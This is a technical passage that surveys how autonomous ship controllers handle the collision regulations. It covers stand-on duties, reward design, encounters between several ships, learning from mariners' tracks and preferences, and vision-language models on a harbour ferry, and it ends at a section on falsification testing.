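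The partial order can also be used to explain a breach. For each broken duty, the program checks whether the ship could have kept that duty on another track without doing worse on anything ranked above it or not ranked against it. If no such track existed, the breach was forced. In seven simulated encounters of two to four ships, no ships collided and every breach was forced. In the triangle, each ship had to give way to one neighbour and stand on for the other, and all three turned to starboard, breaking their stand-on duties. A reward-trained policy might do the same, but its owner could explain the breach only by citing a total score.

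These results come from simulations in which no ship used a learned controller. The program found the equilibria by checking combinations of tracks, up to about 165,000 in one encounter, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of ships. Whether a breach was forced also depends on the list of tracks, because a longer list might include a track that keeps every duty.

Ships must still choose between duties that are left unranked. When several equilibria exist, Lercher and colleagues assume that the law provides a score for picking one. The COLREGs provide none, so the researchers wrote their own. It first minimises collisions, then the sum of breaches of the other duties across all ships, scaled to comparable sizes. In one encounter with both a crossing and an overtaking ship, this score selected an outcome that kept every give-way duty and broke two stand-on duties.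 The choice of which duties to break still depended on a weighted sum, but only among outcomes that the legal priorities allowed.

The ships also have to agree on the result before they manoeuvre. In the more thorough of the two procedures Lercher and colleagues tested, the ships exchanged between 22 and 271 proposed sets of tracks per encounter. A fishing boat whose crew steers by eye cannot take part in that exchange.

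## Ships that do not give way and encounters with several ships

A crew that steers by eye does not send out proposed tracks, so a controller usually has to infer what another ship will do from how it moves. This inference matters most for the stand-on vessel, because its duty under Rule 17 depends on what the give-way vessel does.

### The stages of Rule 17

At first the stand-on vessel must keep its course and speed. This gives the crew of the give-way vessel a predictable track to plan around.

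Rule 17(a)(ii) then allows the stand-on vessel to act alone as soon as it becomes apparent to its crew that the other vessel is not taking appropriate action. Once the ships are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision by itself, Rule 17(b) requires the stand-on vessel to do whatever will best help to avoid one.

Under Rule 17(c), a stand-on vessel that uses this permission in a crossing between power-driven ships should, if circumstances allow, avoid turning to port for a vessel on its own port side. The give-way vessel still has to keep clear throughout.

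The reason for the limit on port turns is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose the own ship is heading north at 8 metres per second and a target from its port side is heading east at the same speed. They will collide in 240 seconds, and the target must give way. If the target alone turns 41 degrees to starboard, DCPA rises from zero to about 950 m. If both ships make that turn, it rises to about 1,780 m. But if the own ship turns 41 degrees to port just as the target turns to starboard, the two turns cancel. DCPA is zero again, and the collision is now only 170 seconds away. (These are instant turns, as in the earlier examples.)

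If the target never reacts, a 41-degree turn by the own ship gives about 950 m of clearance in either direction. The port turn becomes dangerous only when the other crew eventually manoeuvre as the rules require.

### A permission that depends on another crew

"Apparent" is hard to program because the only evidence is the other ship's track. Salter's two sources put the start of a manoeuvre anywhere from 12 minutes to about four minutes before the closest approach. A give-way ship still holding its course eight minutes into that range leaves the same track whether nobody is looking out or the crew plans to turn later.

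Sensors add a delay in detecting another vessel's turn. *Towards A COLREGs Compliant Autonomous Surface Vessel in a Constrained Channel* (Meyers, McCord and colleagues, 2022) describes a small craft that tracked other vessels by radar on the Charles River in Boston. The radar rotates once every 2.5 seconds and supplies positions, from which a filter estimates each vessel's velocity, assuming it is roughly constant. When a vessel turns, the filter's predictions become inaccurate, and it needs several rotations to estimate the new course.

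Under Rule 34(d) of the treaty, a crew that doubts whether another vessel is doing enough to avoid a collision must signal this doubt with at least five short, rapid blasts on the whistle. Krasowski and Althoff's policy has no action for sounding the whistle.

Permissions are also hard to express in a reward function. A bonus for acting turns the permission into a duty, and a penalty turns it into a ban. If acting earns neither, the other reward terms determine whether the ship acts, and a term for collision risk usually favours acting at once.

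Constraints can express the stages better. A mask could allow the ship only to keep its course and speed until some trigger, then also allow it to turn to starboard or slow down, and finally stop it from keeping its course and speed once Rule 17(b) applies. The designer would still have to define the trigger. The fixed trigger in Salter's MAXCMAS program is simple to check, but it makes action compulsory when the treaty may merely permit it. Meyers and colleagues describe only the first stage, in which their craft holds its course when a vessel crosses from the left.

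### What the mask does instead

Krasowski and Althoff's statechart has no permissive stage. In the 240-second example, it would have kept the own ship on its course and at its speed until roughly four minutes before the collision, when the emergency controller takes over and must act.

Because the program allows for everywhere the target could go, this emergency begins much earlier than the one in Rule 17(b), which applies when the target can no longer avoid a collision by its own action alone. It can begin even when the target is already giving way, since the target could turn back. In the example, with 240 seconds left, the target can still open a gap of 950 m by itself. The treaty therefore at most permits the own ship to act, so Rule 17(c) limits its turn.

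When a ship crosses from port, the controller normally steers for a point behind that ship's stern. This point lies to port, so the controller turns to port, which ships should avoid under Rule 17(c). Krasowski and Althoff do not discuss this part of the rule. The controller recalculates the point as the target moves, which might help if the target turned late, but their experiments could not test this because no target responded to the own ship. The absence of collisions is therefore not evidence that the port turn is safe.

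The missing stage also affects the violation count. The formula counts a violation when a stand-on ship's heading has changed by 10 degrees, unless an emergency has begun. If an unmasked policy made a lawful starboard turn under Rule 17(a)(ii), the formula would therefore count a violation at every step. It would count none if the policy slowed down instead, because it checks only heading, although Rule 17 requires a stand-on ship to keep both its course and its speed.

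### Rewards that make every ship give way

In *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships*, Waltz and Okhrin (2022) avoid the stand-on problem by assuming that the own ship is responsible for preventing every collision. They make this assumption because their target ships move in straight lines and never react.

The controlled ship is a simulated tanker 320 m long. Its policy is a deep Q-network, a value-based method that uses a neural network. Every three seconds, the policy moves the rudder five degrees to either side or leaves it where it is. It cannot change the engine setting, which gives a speed of about 7.4 metres per second on a straight course.

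The network has two recurrent parts, which process a list item by item and keep a running summary. One processes the target ships in order of rising risk, so the same network can handle any number of them. The other processes the current situation and the two before it, which helps when a single observation is noisy or incomplete.

The COLREGs term in the reward penalises the own ship for turning to port while a target is meeting it head-on or crossing from starboard. The reward has no term for a target crossing from port. The policy receives a label that identifies such an encounter, but the reward does not encourage it to hold its course.

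A separate term penalises collision risk. For a target on an exact collision course and still well away, the printed formula reduces to

risk = e^(−0.00093 × TCPA)

with TCPA in seconds. The risk is 0.51 at 12 minutes and 0.80 at four minutes, whichever ship has to give way. A small penalty for using the rudder might have encouraged a stand-on ship to wait, but it applies only while every target's risk is 0.2 or less. A target on a collision course exceeds that level about 29 minutes ahead. Waltz and Okhrin's test encounters begin 25 minutes ahead, so a stand-on ship in them has a reason to turn from the start, and turning to port for a ship on its port side costs nothing extra.

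Waltz and Okhrin tested the policy in 24 single-ship encounters with a target of equal speed, rotating the target's heading by 14.4 degrees each time. In the first 11, the target comes from port, so Rule 15 makes the own ship the stand-on vessel. They report that the own ship made a turning manoeuvre in the first six, which they praise as proactive. No target entered the own ship's safety zone, which extends one to three ship lengths depending on direction. Turning is reasonable when the target will never react, but the policy has no way of learning to behave differently towards a ship that is about to give way.

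The reward of Zhao and colleagues also lacks a stand-on term, as the crossing test described earlier showed.

### One ship to starboard and one astern

Rule 17 opens with the case where "one of two vessels" must keep clear. With a third ship present, the own ship may have to keep clear of one ship while holding its course and speed for the other.

In the crossing from the first section, the own ship is heading north at 8 metres per second and must give way to a target from starboard. Suppose there is also a faster ship, 500 m to the east of the own ship and 400 m behind it, heading north at 10 metres per second. This ship is overtaking, so it must keep clear, and the own ship must hold its course and speed for it.

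| Own ship's action | DCPA to crossing ship | DCPA to overtaking ship | Duty it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course and speed | 354 m | 500 m | Giving way to the crossing ship |
| Turn 30 degrees to starboard | 1,530 m | 13 m | Holding course for the overtaking ship |
| Halve speed | 1,790 m | 500 m | Holding speed for the overtaking ship |
| Turn 60 degrees to port | 1,990 m | 640 m, the present distance | Holding course for the overtaking ship, and not crossing ahead of the other |

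The usual starboard turn takes the own ship across the bow of the overtaking ship in about two minutes. Slowing down also breaks the stand-on duty, but it does no harm because the overtaking ship passes sooner and at the same distance. Waltz and Okhrin's policy could not slow the ship because it does not control speed, and Krasowski and Althoff's crossing formula would reject this action.

The 13 m figure assumes that the overtaking ship carries on. But that ship also has the crossing ship to starboard, at a DCPA of about 480 m, so it has to give way to it too. If the overtaking ship and the own ship turned 30 degrees to starboard at the same time, they would stay more than 600 m apart. A mariner on the own ship would look astern, and perhaps use the radio, before deciding whether the turn was safe.

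### Whether the treaty already has an answer

Krasowski and Althoff find no order of priority in the COLREGs for such conflicts, and they want regulators to address this before autonomous ships enter commercial service. Until then, they argue, nobody can verify a controller in such traffic because there is no clear specification to verify it against. Waltz and Okhrin also call the rules insufficiently defined for these encounters, but they let the policy learn how to handle them.

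The opposing argument is based on Rule 2, which requires the precautions of ordinary seamanship and allows for special circumstances. On this reading, a third ship is a special circumstance, and the treaty deliberately leaves the decision to the mariner. Porathe's argument for general wording, which uses an example from the crowded water off Skagen, supports this reading.

Rule 2(b) is a weak basis for this argument because it covers only immediate danger. In the example, the crossing ship is still almost seven minutes from its closest approach. A crew that waited until the danger was immediate would have lost the time when the problem was easy to solve.

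Rule 8 recommends changing course without changing speed only if, among other conditions, the turn does not lead to another close-quarters situation. This counts against the starboard turn unless the overtaking ship also turns. The rule also requires a ship to slow down or stop if necessary to avoid collision or gain time to assess the situation. Together with the duty of good seamanship in Rule 2(a), this requirement gives a crew that slowed down early a good defence.

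The treaty therefore guides a crew better than Krasowski and Althoff suggest, but they are right that it gives a programmer no order of priority to encode. An amendment that only ranked the duties would be a poor remedy. Krasowski and Althoff rank giving way above standing on in their own rulebook. In the example, applying that ranking to each pair of ships would select the starboard turn and bring the own ship within 13 m of the overtaking vessel. A usable specification would have to check each manoeuvre against every ship nearby, as Rule 8 already implies. A technical standard for autonomous ships could include this check without changing the rules for other ships.

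### Treating two ships as one

Another way to handle several ships is to group them. In *COLERGs-constrained safe reinforcement learning for realising MASS's risk-informed collision avoidance decision making*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues merge two target ships into a single obstacle when their risk areas overlap. They argue that if the own ship avoids two neighbouring ships one at a time, clearing the first can create a new risk with the second. Mariners often treat a cluster of boats the same way.

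The method, from a group that includes Liverpool John Moores University, is hierarchical. The upper level divides the task into three objectives (reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and being efficient), and the program combines their estimated values in a weighted sum. Another part of the network evaluates risk and reliability and feeds the result back into learning. The policy chooses among compass headings.

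In a simulated area based on the waters around Zhangzi Island, with three target ships and eight fixed obstacles, the own ship needed 88 search steps to avoid two of the targets separately and 76 to avoid them as a pair. Wang and colleagues report a 91.3% success rate in avoiding collisions during training. They also found that search was 40% more efficient than with a deep Q-network and 12% more efficient than with constrained policy optimisation, a method that maximises reward while limiting expected violations. All of these figures describe the policy's search during training, so they don't measure how often the finished policy would follow the rules in new traffic.

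Merging ships into a single obstacle creates a legal problem, because a ship owes its duties to individual vessels. According to the printed starting positions and courses, one of the merged ships is nearly head-on to the own ship and the other is crossing from its port side. The own ship should turn for the first and stand on for the second. The merged obstacle has only one position and one velocity, which removes the information needed to identify these conflicting duties.

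The COLREGs play little part in the reward, which scores collision risk, steadiness, progress to the destination and exploration regardless of the type of encounter. A separate formula represents good seamanship with a symbol for the "desired" action, but Wang and colleagues do not explain how to calculate that action. They list the difficulty of quantifying good seamanship in the reward as a limitation of the method.

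### How the other ships behave in training

A policy learns what to expect of other ships from the traffic in its simulator. The simplest traffic follows fixed tracks. Waltz and Okhrin train with up to three such ships, and none of the four target ships in Wang and colleagues' first test takes avoiding action. Fixed tracks are easy to simulate and repeat, and a policy trained on them learns not to rely on other ships to avoid a collision.

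A policy trained with ships that never respond also cannot learn anything that depends on a response. In the example, the overtaking ship would always hold its course, so the policy would learn that the starboard turn ends in a near miss, but not that both ships might turn together. It would also never encounter the other ship's late starboard turn, which makes a port turn dangerous. Recorded traffic does not solve this. When Krasowski and Althoff replaced one ship in a recorded encounter with their own, the other ship kept reacting to the ship they had removed.

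If simulated ships react and follow the rules, a stand-on policy could learn that waiting usually works because the other ship gives way. But a give-way policy might learn to ignore its duty to keep clear, since it would seldom collide if every stand-on ship took last-moment avoiding action, as Rule 17(b) requires.

Some simulated ships therefore have to break the rules, and their share affects how long the policy waits before acting. Suppose half of all compliant give-way ships have still not turned five minutes before the closest approach. If 1% of ships in training never give way, a ship that has not turned by then has a 2% chance of being one of them. If 20% never give way, the chance is 33%. Training in the second kind of traffic favours acting much earlier. Whoever sets that percentage helps decide, perhaps without realising it, when another ship's failure to give way becomes "apparent".

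The remaining option is for all the ships to learn at once. In their abstract, Zhao and colleagues describe a cooperative framework in which several ships learn together while taking one another's movements into account. They trained for 2,000 episodes but report only three tests, which were a run past two fixed obstacles, a crossing and a head-on encounter. In the crossing, the target ship holds its course and speed. The printed definition of the policy's observations includes only the own ship's position, heading and motion, although another passage mentions relative positions. They give no passing distances for the crossing or the head-on encounter, and in their conclusion they leave cooperation among several ships to future work. The paper therefore provides no evidence about ships that learned together.

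| Study | Traffic | Most ships in a test, including own ship | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waltz and Okhrin | Up to three ships on straight tracks in training | 8, all running the same policy | No collisions in any test |
| Wang and colleagues | Three or four moving ships, with no avoiding action in the first test | 5 | 91.3% avoidance during training; 76 steps for a merged pair, 88 separately |
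| Zhao and colleagues | Described as cooperative; a steady target in the crossing test | 2 | No collision in one crossing and one head-on encounter |

### Conventions among copies

Waltz and Okhrin come closest to testing learned ships against one another. They first tested their policy on the Imazu problems, a standard set that includes 18 encounters with several ships. The policy avoided every collision and did not cross ahead of a target. A planner based on velocity obstacles also avoided collisions but crossed ahead in some cases. Another planner, which treats other ships as repelling forces, collided in two cases.

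In the next test, four ships, and later eight, started in a ring, each heading for the opposite side and steered by a copy of the policy. Without steering, all would have met in the middle after 25 minutes. Every ship turned right and then left, and all arrived safely. The eight ships followed a nearly circular path, like cars on a roundabout. In training, the policy had encountered at most three other ships, none of which turned.

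The copies had not trained together, so they could not have developed a convention of their own. Their turns matched because they shared one network, which had been trained with a reward for turning right for ships ahead or to starboard. A human crew would recognise the manoeuvre. In the ring of four, each ship has one vessel ahead and another to starboard, and both call for a starboard turn. Each ship also breaks its duty to stand on for the vessel to port, but none of the others depends on it to hold its course.

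Ships trained together could learn conventions that other ships do not share. In a head-on encounter, two ships are as safe if both turn to port as if both turn to starboard, so without a COLREGs term in the reward, one training run could settle on port and another on starboard. Ships from the same run would pass each other safely, but ships from different runs could turn into each other's path. A penalty for port turns removes this ambiguity, but it does not determine when to turn, how far, or which of two ships should slow down. Ships trained together could also come to treat a two-degree course change as a signal, since their instruments would register it, but a lookout on another ship would probably miss it. Rule 8 requires changes large enough for other crews to notice, and a reward for jointly trained ships would need a term for that.

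Testing ships that run different policies together would reveal such habits. Waltz and Okhrin trained their design 15 more times from different random starts to check that learning was stable, but every ship in the ring ran the network from the original run. Putting policies from several of those runs in the same ring would have shown whether they could also handle ships running a different policy. Crews in a bridge simulator would be a harder test, since some of them would stand on.

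## Learning seamanship from mariners and from general-purpose models

Crews in a simulator can also supply training material. Researchers can collect examples of good seamanship, instead of trying to write it down as Salter did, and have a program find what the examples have in common. Imitation learning copies the actions that mariners took. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain those actions. Preference learning builds a reward function from experts' opinions on which of two manoeuvres is better.

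### Copying ships in the Singapore Strait

Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, treats steering as a prediction problem. For each moment of a recorded voyage, the program takes a description s of the situation and the action a that the ship took next. It then adjusts the policy π to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (π(s) − a)²

This needs no reward function. The policy can pick up the COLREGs only from ships that obeyed them.

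In *ShipNaviSim*, Pham, Brahmanage and Kumar (2025) used behaviour cloning to train a policy on two years of AIS records from the Singapore Strait. They chose an area of about 7 by 8 km where ships entering and leaving the port cross the through traffic, and kept only tankers and cargo ships, which left 8,437 tracks for training and 2,948 for testing. Every ten seconds, the policy receives the ship's destination, its state and the states of the ten nearest ships, and outputs a change in position and heading. The best version also receives the previous five steps.

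In most tests the policy controlled one ship while the others replayed their recorded tracks. The policy succeeded if its ship came within 200 m of the recorded ship's final position. The researchers followed domain experts in counting a near miss whenever another vessel was within three cables, or about 555 m.

| Ship in the test traffic | Reached destination | Share of time steps with a near miss |
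|---|---|---|
| Recorded ships | 100% | 15.4% |
| Cloned policy | 76.8% | 20.6% |
| Cloned policy, with half the ships in view also running it | 69.6% | 17.8% |
| Autobot, a network built to forecast movement | 24.4% | 15.1% |

Autobot had slightly fewer near misses than the human crews, but only because it often left the area, which ended the run before the closest encounters.

Pham and colleagues conclude that their policy can behave like human experts. Those experts were the crews of whichever tankers and cargo ships passed through the strait, and their ships spent 15% of their time in what the study calls near misses. Either ships there routinely pass too close, or the 555 m near-miss limit is too strict for such crowded water. Cloning can't show which is true, because a perfect copy would spend the same 15% of its time in near misses either way. The study did not measure whether ships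 followed the COLREGs.

The researchers report that the policy's average distance from the recorded track was about 61 m, much less than a ship's length. However, their printed formula takes the square root of the whole sum before dividing by the number of steps. Read literally, it would give a ship that stayed 600 m off the track for 100 steps a score of only 60 m.

Squared error also causes trouble when mariners choose different manoeuvres. Rule 13 lets a ship overtake on either side. If half the recorded ships turn 15 degrees to port and half 15 degrees to starboard in the same situation, the prediction with the smallest squared error is no turn, which takes the ship straight towards the other ship's stern.

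### What the tracks leave out

AIS records where a ship went, but not what its crew saw, intended or agreed with another ship by radio. A ship that holds its course may be standing on correctly, keeping to an agreement, or sailing with nobody on look-out, and its track can be the same in all three cases. In Singapore, port staff watch traffic by radar and step in when they foresee danger in the next 10 to 20 minutes, so some turns in the data may follow instructions that the policy never receives.

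Pham and colleagues removed tugs and fishing boats from the data because they wanted to study large ships. In the remaining data, a tanker that turned to avoid a fishing boat appears to have turned for no reason. Including every AIS record would only partly solve this, since many small craft are not required to carry AIS.

The strait's records are also widely spaced in time, at one to two minutes apart, and the researchers filled the gaps with straight lines. A ship moving at 8 metres per second covers 480 to 960 metres between records, so its track does not show exactly when it began to turn or whether it made one large alteration or several small ones, both of which matter under Rules 8 and 16.

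The straight lines also make prediction too easy. When records are a minute apart, five out of six recorded actions repeat the one before, so a policy that can see its own past steps may learn to repeat itself. This might explain why hiding the nearby ships from the policy with five steps of history cut its arrival rate on the training traffic from 81% to 9%. The researchers take the drop as evidence that the policy had learned to respond to other vessels, but being unable to see traffic does not obviously explain why a ship would miss its destination so often. The same change lowered the arrival rate of the policy without history by only about five percentage points and hardly affected its near-miss rate.

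Krasowski and Althoff found that dangerous encounters are scarce in AIS data, so a cloned policy would have very few examples to learn from of the last-moment action that Rule 17(b) requires. The policy may also create dangers itself, because a small steering error takes the ship somewhere no recorded crew would have been, which makes the next prediction less reliable, and the errors can build up.

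Even with complete records, a cloned policy would learn what mariners usually do, including habits like those of Porathe's ferries, rather than what a competent mariner ought to do. If breaches are common in the data, the policy cannot distinguish them from compliant behaviour.

### Choosing whose manoeuvres to copy

A researcher can reduce this problem by choosing the crew carefully. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Experienced captains vs. conventional AI* (2026) describes how a group led by Takefumi Higaki trained a planner on the manoeuvres of Fukae-Maru, Kobe University's training ship. The ship operates in the Seto Inland Sea, which has dense traffic, narrow channels and hundreds of islands.

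Their planner uses diffusion, the method behind many image generators. It starts with a random track and refines it in steps until it resembles the tracks in the data. Because it produces one complete track from the range that mariners might choose, it can overtake on either side without averaging the two options. The group compared it with two other imitation learners, and it coped with situations that they handled poorly. In simulated encounters, it consistently followed the COLREGs and kept a safe distance.

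The planner also kept to the right within the lanes of the Akashi Kaikyo Traffic Route, a local convention that nobody had programmed. This is the best argument for imitation, because a designer who writes a reward can include only the customs they think of. But the planner learned to keep right from Fukae-Maru's crew, and it would have learned a bad habit the same way. Choosing to imitate a training ship, rather than every ship in the strait, is therefore a judgment about good seamanship. The designer makes that judgment once, when selecting the data, and doesn't write it into any formula.

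### Inferring what captains want

In inverse reinforcement learning, the program assumes that mariners act roughly as if they were maximising some reward, and tries to find it. The common "maximum entropy" version assumes that

probability of a track ∝ e^G

where G is the track's total reward. The program starts with a guess at the reward and calculates which tracks would then be likely. It compares these with the mariners' tracks, for example on average passing distance and time lost, and adjusts the reward until the two sets match.

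Suppose that in some crossing, 90% of captains pass behind the target and 10% cross ahead. Under the formula, the reward for passing behind must be higher by ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2 points. If 99% passed behind, the difference would be about 4.6. The program measures how strongly captains seem to prefer one option, but it cannot mark an option as forbidden.

Higaki, Hashimoto and Yoshioka (2022), in *Investigation and Imitation of Human Captains' Maneuver Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this method to experienced captains steering through congested water in a simulator. They estimated a reward from the captains' tracks and searched for the highest-scoring route, which avoided several ships and complied with the COLREGs. In *Data-Driven Route Planning for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2025), the same researchers examined this method alongside imitation learning and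 diffusion, using captains' simulator runs and records from the ship Fukae-Maru. They again obtained rewards consistent with the COLREGs.

In the example, a ship that searches for the highest-scoring route would pass behind every time, and the 10% of captains who crossed ahead would have no influence on its choice. The method can therefore filter out occasional lapses, which a controller that copied the captains faithfully would reproduce. But it also turns a habit that most captains share into one the ship always follows.

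The inferred reward is also not unique. Potential-based shaping, described earlier, changes a reward without changing the best policy, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish the two versions. Ambiguity about a mariner's motives matters more. A captain who passes a mile away may be obeying Rule 8, following company orders or trying not to alarm the passengers. These motives lead to the same track in ordinary traffic but perhaps to different ones in an emergency.

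Simulator runs have advantages over AIS data because researchers can stage rare encounters as often as they like, and captains who know they are being recorded probably follow the rules more closely. In *Physics-Informed Imitation Learning for Autonomous Ships*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues collected expert demonstrations in a systematically designed series of complex encounters between several ships. They then trained a reward model that takes account of physics, and report that the resulting policy manoeuvred much as the experts did. They also say that the learned rewards "inherently ensure" compliance with the COLREGs, which is too strong a claim, because demonstrations can teach compliance only as far as the experts complied, and the policy may still go wrong in encounters unlike the ones they sailed.

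### Expert judgment in the Dover Strait

Researchers can also take numbers from expert runs and put them into a reward by hand. Zhao, Li and Zhang, in *Multi-ship Collision Avoidance Control Strategy in Close-quarters Situations*, did this for a ferry crossing the Dover Strait, which about 400 ships pass through each day. Through traffic keeps to one-way lanes, and Rule 10 requires a crossing ship to keep its heading as close to right angles to them as practicable. In the southwest-bound lane, a ferry can meet one ship after another from starboard and has to give way to each.

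Several experts steered a simulated ferry at 16 knots through such traffic, with the other ships moving at 14 knots. They typically altered course by 25 to 30 degrees, and the researchers measured the situation at the moment they began:

| Measure | First ship | Second ship |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 4–5 nautical miles | 5–6 nautical miles |
| TCPA | 10–12 minutes | 12–14 minutes |
| DCPA | 0.2–4.5 nautical miles | 0.3–4.5 nautical miles |

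The times are close to the 12 minutes that Salter's master mariner wanted and more than twice the textbook's 4.3 minutes. The DCPA range, from about 370 m to more than 8 km, is too wide to base a threshold on.

Distance and time are hard to separate here because the ships' speeds were fixed. At half those speeds, two ships on a collision course at right angles would still be about 23 minutes from impact when four miles apart. To use the experts' figures in slower traffic, a designer would have to know whether the experts were judging by distance or by time, and there is no way to tell from these runs.

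The researchers also interviewed experienced captains, who advised that a late change of speed often achieves little, especially in a large ship. They built a decision procedure from the runs and the interviews. The ferry groups the ships approaching from starboard, turns to avoid the first, and comes back by 15 degrees or more once there is room to pass ahead of the second. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to refine a policy from an earlier project, with rewards for following the route and avoiding collisions. They say that they used the experts' figures in these rewards but do not print the formulas.

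In the only test, a simulated crossing, the ferry passed safely between three other ships. Zhao, Li and Zhang give no success rate and did not train a policy without the experts' figures, so we can't tell how much the expertise contributed.

Their procedure also shows how hard it is to separate seamanship from the rest of a captain's job. They explain that the ferry does not wait for all the ships to pass because it cannot fall behind schedule. A court might not accept a timetable as a reason for crossing ahead, but captains have to keep to timetables, so their advice and their tracks will reflect what their employers expect as well as what is safe.

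### Asking which manoeuvre is better

Experts can also judge manoeuvres that they would never carry out themselves. In preference learning, they look at pairs of tracks and pick the better one of each pair. A standard model, which imitation's *Preference Comparisons*, the documentation of a software library, describes, gives the probability that an expert prefers track A to track B as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(G_A − G_B))

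The program adjusts the reward function until these probabilities fit the experts' answers. If nine masters in ten prefer passing behind to crossing ahead, the difference in reward is about 2.2 points, as in the earlier example. It now reflects how many experts approve of a manoeuvre rather than how many ships perform it. Of the methods here, this one comes closest to learning what a mariner ought to do.

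Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, used comparisons between simulated flights to capture how fast-jet pilots handle an aircraft. Their program turned these preferences into a "reward tree", a set of readable rules that scores a flight and shows the reason for the score. They trained a policy on the tree, used the policy to produce new flights, and collected more preferences to improve both the tree and the policy.

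The same procedure would suit ships. A simulator could generate as many near-collisions as the experts were willing to judge, and a maritime lawyer could read the tree. But disagreement among masters would remain a problem. If five of ten masters prefer one track and five prefer the other, the formula gives both tracks equal reward, as it would if all ten found them equally good and chose at random. Salter's agreed answers also obscured this difference between disagreement and indifference.

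The wording of the question also matters, because a master may describe custom when asked "Which would you have done?" and the law when asked "Which follows the rules better?" Before collecting answers, a researcher would have to decide whether the controller should learn custom or law.

### Recognising what geometry misses

The ship policies above mostly work from positions, courses and speeds. A flag, smoke or a person in the water can change what a good mariner would do without changing any of those numbers. For example, small vessels with divers below show a blue-and-white flag under Rule 27, and Rule 18 requires a power-driven ship to keep out of their way.

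Vision-language models, general-purpose AI models trained on huge amounts of text and images, can interpret such signs without training on ships. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) tested them on a narrow task. When something unusual happens to an uncrewed vessel, an operator ashore may need from 20 seconds to several minutes to take over. The model chooses one cautious movement for that interval.

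The researchers prepared 40 harbour scenes from the camera of a small research ferry in Norway, ten each with a diver flag, a person overboard, a fire and a warning sign. The flags and people were real, but an image generator had added the fires and signs. The researchers tested ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all since superseded.

They first asked each model to describe the hazard, explain why it mattered and suggest an action. GPT-5 then compared the answers with descriptions written by people and scored them from 0 to 1. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5 itself scored 0.87 but took 59 seconds, while the older GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under six. Using GPT-5 as the judge might have favoured OpenAI's models, but they also led the next test, in which people set the standard.

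In that test, the models saw up to 15 numbered paths drawn on the camera image and had to choose one or tell the ferry to hold its position. At least 11 people rated the options for each scene. An option was acceptable if 60% of the raters accepted it, and up to three could count as best. Each model answered three times, and the majority choice counted.

| Method | Acceptable choice | Best choice | Response time |
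|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 68% | 48% | 16.1 s |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 60% | 40% | 6.7 s |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 43% | 5.8 s |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | none |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% | none |

The best model made an acceptable choice in 27 of 40 scenes, against 20 for the fixed starboard rule. With so few scenes, the 95% confidence intervals overlap (52% to 80% for the model, 35% to 65% for the rule). The raters also saw only a single forward view, so agreement with them does not prove good seamanship.

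Most of the poor descriptions involved small, inconspicuous signs. About 64% of answers about diver flags fell into the lowest-scoring quarter, compared with 1% of those about fires. The models often misidentified the flag as an ordinary buoy. Some then gave sensible general advice, such as slowing down, without recognizing that there might be divers. An operator reading that advice could easily think the model had interpreted the scene correctly.

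For the fires, the researchers simulated a minute of movement at one knot. The model's choices took the ferry an average of 3.5 m further from the fire, while keeping course took it 4.3 m closer. But the ferry gained 19.5 m in one scene and an average of under 2 m in the other nine, which is hardly better than staying put.

### When the model is slow or wrong

A separate program finds the water in the camera image and offers the model only short, straight paths that stay clear of everything that isn't water, which resembles action masking. The model only chooses among these paths. A conventional controller steers the ferry along the chosen path at one knot, and the operator can override it with a joystick at any moment.

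The ferry holds its position and alerts the operator if there is no clear path or if the model takes too long, returns an error or answers in the wrong format. These defaults don't help when the model confidently picks a bad path. The program checks that a path lies on water but doesn't check that it avoids the divers underneath, so the remaining protections are the low speed and the operator. Even the best model chose something the raters did not accept in 13 of the 40 scenes.

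Christensen and colleagues ran the whole system on the water five times, with a diver flag on a buoy. In the run they describe in detail, the model identified the flag and chose a path up the middle of the channel, away from the buoy. In all five runs, an operator ashore then took control and brought the ferry to the dock. Afterwards, the operators asked for shorter text, warnings drawn on the camera view, and a constant indication of who was in control.

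The model the researchers used afloat took about 30 seconds to respond. That is tolerable for a small ferry starting from rest in a sheltered harbour, but a ship moving at 8 metres per second would travel 240 metres in that time. The model also chooses only once, from a picture taken when the alarm sounded. The researchers recommend using a model that answers in under ten seconds and keeps reassessing the scene, and a slower one when time allows.

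Holding position is a poor default for a large ship, which cannot stop quickly and may be required to keep its course and speed. At sea, the ordinary collision-avoidance controller would have to keep working while the model produced its answer. A mask based on the COLREGs could then supply the paths, and the model could notify it that a vessel had divers below and that Rule 18 applied. Christensen and colleagues did not test this combination, and their paths take no account of the traffic rules.

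The design also depends on a fast monitor that compares each camera image with the vessel's past experience and calls the slower model only when something looks unusual. If the monitor mistook a diver flag for an ordinary buoy, it would not call the model. In the trials on the water, a person triggered the call by hand.

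## Finding the encounters in which a controller breaks the rules

Five runs past a diver flag are too few to estimate how often the harbour ferry's system would fail. Thousands of simulated runs can be just as uninformative if most are easy. Runs that start two ships at random places on open water are usually easy, because the ships pass without either having to do anything.

Tengesdal and Johansen, engineers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, observe that most researchers in the field have built their own simulators, picked some situations and judged the results by eye or by non-standard measures. They warn that researchers with so little evidence can easily miss a controller's faults.

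If a controller breaks a rule in one out of 10,000 random test runs, a tester needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. Falsification, an automated search for situations in which a system breaks its specification, can need far fewer runs because it uses the result of each run to choose the next.

### Keeping a rule that never applied

A run without a crossing satisfies the crossing formula vacuously, whatever the ship does.

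Müller and colleagues trained a policy with PPO on random traffic and tested it in 10,000 random encounters between two ships, using formulas for the three situations in which the own ship must give way. The policy satisfied the formulas in 95.7% of the runs, but a rule applied in only 21% of all runs, even though the researchers had chosen the starting positions to bring about crossings, head-on meetings and overtaking. When a rule did apply, the policy followed it 78.3% of the time.

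The policy also affects whether a rule applies. In these formulas, an encounter must last a minute before it creates a duty, so a ship can avoid the duty by changing course during that minute. The course change might be good early action or aimless wandering, and the formulas treat both the same way.

### Measuring the margin

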